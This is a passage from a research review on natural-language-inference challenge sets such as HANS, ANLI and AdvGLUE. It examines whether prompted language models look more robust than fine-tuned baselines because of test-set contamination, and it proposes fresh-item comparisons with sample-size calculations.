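Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that models withstand this kind of damage to familiar inference benchmarks because of shortcuts in the datasets, not memorisation. The reversal is the best support for this, because memorisation can't explain it on items that no model has seen. With so few items, the difference between the two styles has a standard error of roughly 7 or 8 points for any one model, so DeepSeek's 53% against 49% means little by itself. The agreement between models is more convincing, though they were all tested on the same items, and quirks in the wording could have affected them all in the same way.

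The fresh items can't be used to measure how much memory adds to MNLI scores, because they are easier than MNLI. The models scored between 93% and 100% on the undamaged fresh items, compared with 67% to 89% on MNLI. Some of this gap probably comes from the selection, since removing every pair on which a volunteer disagreed also removes ambiguous pairs. ImageNet became easier in the same way when Recht and colleagues kept only the photographs that workers selected most often.

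For the same reason, the higher retention on the fresh MNLI-style items than on MNLI is not evidence that memory had no effect on MNLI. The simple classifier gets 65.5% of the fresh MNLI-style items right, so these items have stronger cues than the originals. It gets 41.9% of the cue-free items right.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis mention other weaknesses. Most items have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The two styles also differ in more than their cues; for instance, the cue-free hypotheses are longer.

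Models that answer correctly without the evidence may be using background knowledge rather than memorised items or cues in the questions. On the yes/no questions in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with evidence passages, the models kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance performance without any evidence, probably because they already knew the biology. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, which suggests that cues in the questions don't explain the models' performance.

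### What this says about HANS and ANLI

Challenge sets such as HANS test whether a model can ignore a misleading cue when the sentence still contains all the information it needs. Accuracy on damaged input measures something different, and keeping it high may even be a bad sign. Removing the nouns from an MNLI example takes information away, so a model that still gets the label right is probably using a cue. A model that never relied on shortcuts would lose accuracy on these examples and look fragile as a result.

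The fresh items also differ from HANS and ANLI, because nobody wrote them to contain misleading word overlap or to fool a model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that the hosted models may rely on overlap cues in MNLI. Their classifier can't detect these cues because it uses only single words and word pairs from the hypothesis. Still, the prompted models scored 93% to 98% on undamaged cue-free items, which shows that they can draw simple inferences from new sentences without the obvious giveaways. Their scores on the public ANLI test sets are much lower, between 51% and 78%.

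The study also reports no results for BERT, RoBERTa or the other fine-tuned models on the fresh items, so it doesn't compare prompting with fine-tuning on unseen text. On the public ANLI items, Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.2% and the RoBERTa model 56.1%, even though the RoBERTa model had trained on ANLI. Nobody knows how much of that 19-point lead would remain in a new round.

### New challenge sets about negation

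*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the comparison we need because it tests both prompted and fine-tuned models on a newly built challenge set. The set contains six versions of each of 1,202 older inference items about negation. In one group, "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" entails "The cowboy did not fall off a racehorse", but "The cowboy fell off a horse" does not entail "The cowboy fell off a racehorse". Other versions contain a negation that doesn't affect the answer, or two that cancel out. A model that ignores negation gets four of the six versions right.

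| Version | text-davinci-003, best prompt | DeBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, ANLI and FEVER-NLI |
|---|---|---|
| No negation | 99% | 82.0% |
| One negation that doesn't matter | 97% | 86.0% |
| Two that don't matter | 98% | 81.5% |
| Two that cancel out | 89% | 91.0% |
| One that matters | 69% | 5.0% |
| One that matters and one that doesn't | 43% | 5.0% |

If we treat the version without negation as the ordinary set, the prompted model has a smaller gap than DeBERTa on both versions where ignoring negation gives the wrong answer. Its gaps are 30 and 56 points, while DeBERTa's are both 77.

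Exposure may explain part of the 30-point gap. The version with one negation that matters appears to be the older item itself, from a dataset released in 2020. The last version is the better test because its sentences were new. The prompted model still has the smaller gap there, probably not because it had seen the test items. But its score of 43% is below chance (50%), so it shows only that the model is wrong less consistently than DeBERTa. That score also comes from the best of twelve prompting methods.

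Fine-tuning can close this gap entirely. DeBERTa scored 100% on all six versions after further training on examples of the same kind. The prompted model also did much better when She et al. tested negation with short unfinished stories instead of inference pairs. Its continuations made sense in 92% of cases without examples in the prompt and 95% with them. A model may therefore score low on new items partly because the task format is unfamiliar, even if it understands the sentences.

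On another negation set, *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022), the best model was fine-tuned, and every model given only a few examples or none did worse. Crowdworkers edited Wikipedia passages and wrote questions whose answers often change with the edit. The fine-tuned model scored 73.26%, compared with 91.49% for people, and answered every question in a group correctly 42% of the time, compared with 81% for people. This is hardly a fair test of prompting, since the fine-tuned model had trained on 5,832 of the dataset's questions.

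### Ways to make fresh versions of the challenge sets

A new version of HANS, ANLI or a contrast set would rule out different kinds of memorization depending on how much of its content is new.

| Fresh set | Memory of the public items | Memory of source passages or original items | Practice on published patterns or training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS pairs from the published templates | Ruled out | Does not apply | Possible |
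| HANS pairs from new templates | Ruled out | Does not apply | Mostly ruled out |
| New ANLI round on old passages | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| New ANLI round on new passages | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| New contrast edits of the same originals | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| New originals with new edits | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |

HANS is the easiest challenge set to renew because a program can generate new pairs from its published templates, as it can for membership inference. The new pairs should be about as hard as the originals, and there can be enough of them to make sampling error negligible. Lower accuracy on the new pairs would be strong evidence that the model had memorised particular original pairs, but the comparison would not detect a model that had learned the patterns instead.

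Testing whether a model has learned HANS's patterns requires new templates. Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, developed most of what such a test needs, although for another purpose. They identified 118 detailed templates behind HANS, added to its vocabulary, and trained BERT on some of the templates. They then generated four test sets that combined familiar or new words with familiar or new templates. The same design could be used to check for contamination, with "familiar" meaning published. If performance dropped only on new templates, that would suggest the model had learned HANS's patterns and not its individual pairs.

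It could also mean that the new templates are harder. Even new words can cause errors unrelated to memory of a test. When Zhou and Tan had BERT write explanations for sentence pairs with unfamiliar words, 99% mentioned people or places that were not in the sentences. They did not test any prompted models.

A new round of ANLI would need writers, checkers and a model to fool, and the choice of model matters as much as the writing. Whichever model the writers tried to fool would be at a disadvantage, as RoBERTa was before, so a model outside the comparison would be a fairer target than RoBERTa or the prompted model. The passages should be written after the prompted model's training cut-off, since new hypotheses about old Wikipedia passages would not rule out source-text exposure. Even then, a model with task exposure to ANLI would have an advantage.

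For contrast sets, new edits of the same originals have an advantage over a completely new set. A model that has memorised the original labels will tend to get both old and new edits wrong, which lowers both scores about equally. The difference between the scores would then mostly reflect memory of the published edits, provided the new edits are similarly difficult. With another 339 BoolQ examples, the standard error of that difference would be at least about 3 points, so the comparison could detect inflation of 8.9 points but not of 3 or 4.

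Rewording public test items is easier than writing new ones, but it removes less of the effect of memorization. *ConStat* (2024) separately estimates how much of a score depends on the items' exact wording and how much depends on those particular items. For Llama 3 70B on the science questions in ARC, the estimates are 3.4 and 6.6 points respectively, so a reworded test could miss part of the inflation.

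A model can still benefit from a familiar pattern when the items are new, even if a program can produce endless items. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested models on Caesar ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With ordinary English words and a simple prompt, GPT-4o got 82% right with a shift of three places, 40% with six and 34% with nine. The procedure is the same each time, but a shift of three is much more common on the web. A model could have a similar advantage on new HANS pairs made from old templates.

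Fresh items also go out of date. Musawi and Lu point out that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has continued training a model after its stated cut-off. Testing a hosted model also means sending the items to its developer. Zhang, Da and colleagues kept GSM1k private and held back extra problems in case it leaked, but they promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025. It may no longer be fresh for models trained since then.

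## What else could produce the gap, and which comparison would isolate contamination?

Even without contamination, prompted models could have smaller robustness gaps than fine-tuned baselines. There are four main explanations unrelated to what the models saw in training, and each predicts a different pattern of results.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see if it were right |
|---|---|
| Contamination | The prompted model does better on public items than on equally hard fresh ones, while a baseline that never saw the set does not |
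| Adversarial selection | Fine-tuned models that the item writers tried to fool do worse than other fine-tuned models |
| Scale | The gaps of fine-tuned models shrink as the models get larger |
| Shortcuts learned in fine-tuning | The same pretrained model has a larger gap after fine-tuning than when prompted |
| Run-to-run variation | Repeating the fine-tuning changes the gap about as much as switching to prompting does |

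Several of these could be true of the same comparison.

### Items chosen because they fooled the baselines

ANLI's test sets include only hypotheses that fooled the target model (BERT in round 1, RoBERTa after that), which lowers that model's score however good it is. Suppose two models each label 80% of a pool of hypotheses correctly and make unrelated mistakes. If we keep only the hypotheses that the first model gets wrong, it scores 0% on them and the second model scores 80%.

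Later comparisons use retrained copies of the models the writers faced as baselines, but retrained copies repeat most of each other's mistakes. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of MNLI's development items. If their mistakes were unrelated, two runs with 84% accuracy would have agreed on at most 73%.

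ANLI scores suggest that each model is weakest in the rounds that targeted it. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI. BERT scored 22.0, 26.9 and 29.3 on the three rounds, and RoBERTa scored 29.2, 26.2 and 25.7. (These are apparently F1 scores, and random guessing would score about 33.) RoBERTa is usually the better model, but it beat BERT only in round 1, where BERT was the target.

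AdvGLUE kept automatic alterations only if they misled BERT and RoBERTa models. In Si and colleagues' results, RoBERTa's average gap on AdvGLUE is 40.0 points, compared with 30.6 for ALBERT and 30.8 for DeBERTa. On the inference task RTE, RoBERTa lost 41.2 points and DeBERTa only 11.3. RoBERTa's average gap is about 25 points larger than code-davinci-002's, and using DeBERTa for the comparison instead removes about 9 of those points. Filtering the alterations against RoBERTa could account for more than 9 points, since an alteration that fools RoBERTa may also fool related models, or for less, since DeBERTa may be a better model.

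HANS, PAWS and the contrast sets were not filtered this way, so prompting's advantage on them needs another explanation.

### Scale

A difference in model size alone can make prompting look more robust than fine-tuning. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that Si and colleagues compared RoBERTa with a model about 500 times larger. They ran their own comparison with open OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. They gave each model 16 examples from RTE or MNLI, either in the prompt or for fine-tuning, and tested it on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

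Prompting the largest model beat fine-tuning the 350-million-parameter one by 9 points with RTE examples and 7 with MNLI examples. Si and colleagues found a similar gap, but here both models were pretrained on the same text. Contamination could still contribute, because larger models memorize more of their training text. But the fine-tuned models also improved with size, which fits the explanation that scale produces the gap.

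However, scale alone does not remove the shortcuts. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two much newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 1,000 MNLI examples. The models scored 99.9% and 99.2%, respectively, on the HANS pairs where the heuristics give the right answer, but only 39.2% and 45.1%, below chance, on the pairs where the heuristics give the wrong answer.

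A RoBERTa model about 60 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B did better on those pairs, averaging 48.2%. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned it on all of MNLI in *Looking at the Overlooked*, and the larger training set may explain the better score. Mosbach and colleagues' more encouraging results come from lexical overlap alone, the heuristic that code-davinci-002 also resists best, whereas Gao and colleagues tested all three heuristics.

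HANS had been public for years when Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 came out. If either model's original training data included it, that exposure did not prevent these errors after fine-tuning.

### Shortcuts learned in fine-tuning

The overlap rule often gives the right answer on MNLI. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that crowdworkers may have reused the premise's words because that was the quickest way to write an entailed hypothesis. A model trained on thousands of these pairs can learn the rule from them, while a prompted model sees only a few in its prompt.

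Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* by prompting RoBERTa without examples, then fine-tuning the same weights on 512 examples per label. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.3% on MNLI but fell from 62.6% to 54.8% on HANS. The F1 score rose from 35.4 to 82.1 on QQP but fell from 51.8 to 29.6 on PAWS. For HANS pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic is wrong, median accuracy fell below 10%.

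This is good evidence that fine-tuning can create a gap without contamination. RoBERTa's training data very probably did not include HANS or PAWS, and in any case the weights were the same at the start. Rajaee and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT, which predates HANS. When they prompted it without examples, it showed no bias towards either label, but fine-tuning it on a few examples biased it towards "entailment".

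These prompted models could hardly do the task, though, so they had little accuracy to lose. Code-davinci-002 did much better on MNLI but still relied on two of the HANS heuristics, which Si and colleagues suspect it learned in pretraining. Rajaee and colleagues' result makes pretraining a less likely source of the heuristics in BERT, but it doesn't show what a much larger model learns from more varied text.

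Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, also report that models can generalise more flexibly from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on the same information. Their results make it more plausible that prompting has an advantage on challenge sets, but do not show that it does, because they studied other kinds of generalisation, such as reversing a stated relation.

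### Luck in the baseline's training run

McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 BERT models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer, they scored from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Some models always predicted that a sentence like "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor", while the best model got 66% of such pairs right.

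Those pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so going from the worst run to the best would change the overall score by about 8 points, nearly as much as the 9.7 points by which RoBERTa's gap exceeds code-davinci-002's. But those two runs are the extremes of 100, and a typical run would differ from the average by about 2 points. For RoBERTa, Rajaee and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.4 points in the overall HANS score. They trained only three copies, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that luck could explain part of the difference in gaps and is unlikely to explain all of it.

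The training recipe adds more uncertainty. McCoy, Min and Linzen's results average about 57% for BERT on HANS, whereas Rajaee and colleagues got 63.9% with a similar BERT model and the same number of passes through MNLI. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that training BERT for more than 10 passes significantly improves its HANS score, but Rajaee and colleagues found little benefit from 20 passes. BERT's score rose from 63.9% to 65.8%, and RoBERTa's fell from 73.3% to 73.0%.

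The performance of prompted models also varies with the examples in the prompt. Mosbach and colleagues prompted the 30-billion-parameter OPT model with ten different sets of MNLI examples, and it did well on HANS with only four of them. A fair comparison therefore needs several fine-tuning runs and several prompts.

### What the errors can tell us

HANS includes pairs where a heuristic gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one, and memorised labels should help on both. If a model recalls the correct label for a share m of each group, the difference between its scores on the two groups shrinks to 1 − m times what it would have been. The robustness gap shrinks by the same factor when a model has seen the same share m of both test sets. Code-davinci-002 still has a difference of 30 points for the subsequence heuristic and 45 for the constituent heuristic, so its recall of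 the HANS labels was far from complete.

The same reasoning applies to lexical overlap, where the model scored 96.9% on the countering pairs and 87.9% on the supporting ones. Memorising the same share m of labels in both groups multiplies the difference in accuracy by 1 − m, which can shrink the difference but not reverse it. If m were 28%, the model's accuracy on the countering pairs would still be about 96% without the memorised labels. Something other than memorisation must explain why the model resists this heuristic, unless it recalled labels for the countering pairs much more often than for the supporting ones.

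Learning HANS's patterns is harder to rule out this way than learning its individual labels. A model that had learned the lexical overlap patterns better than the others would show the same result. But the lexical overlap pairs may just be easier. BERT, which never saw HANS in pretraining, also does best on them among the pairs that counter a heuristic, averaging 28%, compared with 13% for constituent pairs and 5% for subsequence pairs.

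A breakdown by template would be more informative. Every template is equally common in the HANS file, so a model that learned from it had an equal chance to learn every pattern, including the ones that BERT almost always gets wrong. BERT averaged 45% on countering pairs with a conjunction, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but only 1% on passives. Si and colleagues published code-davinci-002's predictions, so anyone could check whether the same templates are hard for it. If so, that would be evidence that it didn't learn the patterns from HANS.

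### Prompting and fine-tuning from the same weights

The most direct test of whether prompting itself is more robust is to prompt and fine-tune models that start from the same pretrained weights. Mosbach and colleagues did this at every OPT size. With RTE examples, fine-tuning beat prompting on HANS by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 at 13 billion, but trailed by 2 at 30 billion. With MNLI examples, fine-tuning led by 9, 8 and 0 points at the same three sizes.

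They conclude that fine-tuning is better even at the largest size. That conclusion seems to depend on choosing the fine-tuned checkpoint by its HANS score, which gives fine-tuning an unfair advantage. The figures above, which come from checkpoints chosen on the ordinary set, show no clear difference at 30 billion parameters. Pythia, another family of open models, gave similar results on RTE, with fine-tuning ahead by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and 6 at 12 billion.

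We can learn little from the experiment about PAWS, where prompting had its largest advantage in Si and colleagues' comparison. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned OPT models scored higher on QQP, the ordinary set, than they would have by always giving the most common answer. The other 60 had not learned the ordinary task, so we can't use them to judge whether fine-tuning is robust.

If an OPT model's pretraining data included HANS, its prompted and fine-tuned versions both start from the same weights, including whatever the model memorized. Comparing them therefore removes contamination as a difference between the models, but prompting and fine-tuning may draw on the memorized material to different degrees.

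Fine-tuning could strengthen a model's memory of a label. It teaches the model which answers to choose between, so a label the model could not produce when prompted may then affect its choice. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that an advantage on leaked items can fade and return with further training, which is consistent with this.

Fine-tuning could also overwrite what the model had memorised. Utama and colleagues found that penalising the model for moving its weights far from their pretrained values raised its HANS score after fine-tuning from 54.8% to 60.2%, so ordinary fine-tuning apparently destroys some useful knowledge. Memorised HANS labels may be especially vulnerable because MNLI trains the model to answer "entailment" when the words overlap, which agrees with the labels of the supporting pairs but contradicts those of the countering pairs. Fine-tuning would then erase the memorised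 labels of the countering pairs, which are the ones that would have narrowed the gap.

A difference between the two methods is therefore not evidence of contamination, and finding no difference would not rule it out. The design can show whether prompting has an advantage that doesn't depend on using a larger or newer model.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that it is often unclear whether a natural-language test set is out of distribution, and recommends comparing the two methods on artificial formal languages. A newly generated language would also rule out contamination, but success on it would be weak evidence of how models handle English sentences with misleading word overlap.

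### Controlling what the model has seen

Another option is to prompt models whose training data predate the challenge set. Utama and colleagues' experiment with RoBERTa comes close. But models old enough to have missed HANS are mostly bad at following prompts, as GPT-2's near-chance scores on HANS showed. Comparing an old prompted model with a new one also wouldn't separate the effect of exposure to the challenge set from the effect of scale.

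Testing code-davinci-002 on AdvGLUE avoids that problem, because the set appeared after the model's stated training cut-off and the model can do the tasks. The model's gap is still only 14.9 points, about half of DeBERTa's. This is some of the better evidence that prompted models can have small gaps without having memorized the challenge items, although adversarial selection makes it hard to say how much of the difference between the two models is due to prompting.

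Researchers could also decide what a model sees. They could train two copies of an open model on the same text and add a challenge set to the data of only one, so that the copies differ in nothing but exposure. A better version for HANS would add labelled pairs from a random half of the templates, and only some of the pairs from each. The exposed model could then take three tests:

- pairs it saw;
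- unseen pairs from templates it saw;
- pairs from templates it never saw.

Comparing the first two would measure memory of individual pairs, and comparing the last two would measure learning of the patterns. The unexposed copy would also serve as a check on difficulty. Testing each copy both by prompting and after fine-tuning would show which method benefits more from exposure.

OLMo 2 would be a suitable model because its pretraining data are public. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) already fine-tunes OLMo 2 on MNLI and SNLI and tests it on HANS, ANLI and PAWS, so part of the set-up exists. Such an experiment could show how far exposure to the challenge sets would raise scores, but not whether OpenAI's model had been exposed to them.

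### Public and fresh items for both methods

For a model whose training data are secret, the best comparison is to test both the prompted model and a fine-tuned baseline on public and fresh items. The baseline's change in score shows how much harder the fresh items are, and any further drop in the prompted model's score is a sign of memorisation. The estimate is a difference of differences,

D = (prompted, public − prompted, fresh) − (baseline, public − baseline, fresh).

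The numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented example | Public items | Fresh items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 68% | 63% | 5 points |

Here D is 5 points. If the fresh items are 5 points harder for both models, the other 5 points of the prompted model's 10-point drop are inflation from exposure. The prompted model leads the baseline by 12 points on the public items and by 7 on the fresh ones, so contamination would account for 5 points of the 12-point lead, and the other 7 would need another explanation.

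The baseline must be a model that can't have seen the set, such as BERT for HANS. If the baseline were a fine-tuned copy of the prompted model, both would have the same exposure, and subtracting one drop from the other could cancel the effect we want to measure. Such a copy would still be useful as a third system. If both versions of the large model dropped more than BERT did, that would suggest exposure, and the difference between the two versions would show whether prompting or fine-tuning made more use of it.

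This design removes much of the luck in fine-tuning, since the same trained baseline is scored on both tests and a lucky run should raise both scores. It also corrects for a constant handicap from adversarial selection, but only if the fresh items have the same handicap. If writers produced a new round of ANLI against a different model, RoBERTa might score higher on the new items than on the public ones, which would make D positive even without contamination. A neutral target is fairer for comparing the models on the new round alone, but for this calculation the writers should target the same model as in the public round.

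Small changes in the items can cause the same kind of error. Rajaee and colleagues sorted SNLI pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. On non-entailment pairs, BERT's accuracy was 13.3% when all of the words occurred in the premise and 83.0% when at least 80% but not all did. Fresh HANS pairs could therefore be much easier for BERT if even one word of a five-word hypothesis were missing from the premise, while a prompted model that doesn't rely on overlap might not benefit.

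Interpreting D also requires assuming that added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if one model scores near 100% or near chance. D can't detect task exposure, because that helps on old and new items alike.

### How many items the comparison needs

With different items in each of the four cells, the standard error of D is √(4p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of items per cell. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

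n = 2.8² × 4p(1 − p) / δ².

Detecting an effect of 5 points at 80% accuracy takes about 2,000 items per cell, or 8,000 in all. At 65% accuracy, it takes about 2,900 per cell. To correct the robustness gap as well as the challenge-set score, researchers would also need public and fresh items for the ordinary set. That makes eight cells and doubles the number of items needed in each.

Testing both methods on the same items makes the comparison much cheaper. First, it takes only one public set and one fresh set, so 2,000 items per cell means 4,000 different items instead of 8,000. Second, some items are hard for every model, and comparing the two methods item by item removes that shared variation. If r is the correlation between the methods' successes across items, the number needed in each set becomes

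n = 2,000 × (1 − r).

If the two methods' successes have a correlation of r = 0.5, 1,000 public and 1,000 fresh items would be enough. At 80% accuracy, one method would then succeed and the other fail on 16% of the items. If their successes are unrelated, that rises to 32% and the second saving disappears. A pilot with a few hundred items could estimate the disagreement rate before anyone pays for the rest.

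ANLI has 3,200 public test items, which is enough for this comparison. The BoolQ contrast set has only 339, so the smallest effect the comparison could reliably detect would be about 6 points, even with unlimited fresh items and r = 0.5. The actual minimum is higher because the set's examples come in groups.

HANS has 30,000 pairs, but they come from only 30 templates. If exposure helped with some templates more than others, adding thousands of pairs from the same templates would not make the estimate of its average effect much more certain. A fresh version would need many new templates, with enough pairs from each to measure a model's accuracy on that template well.
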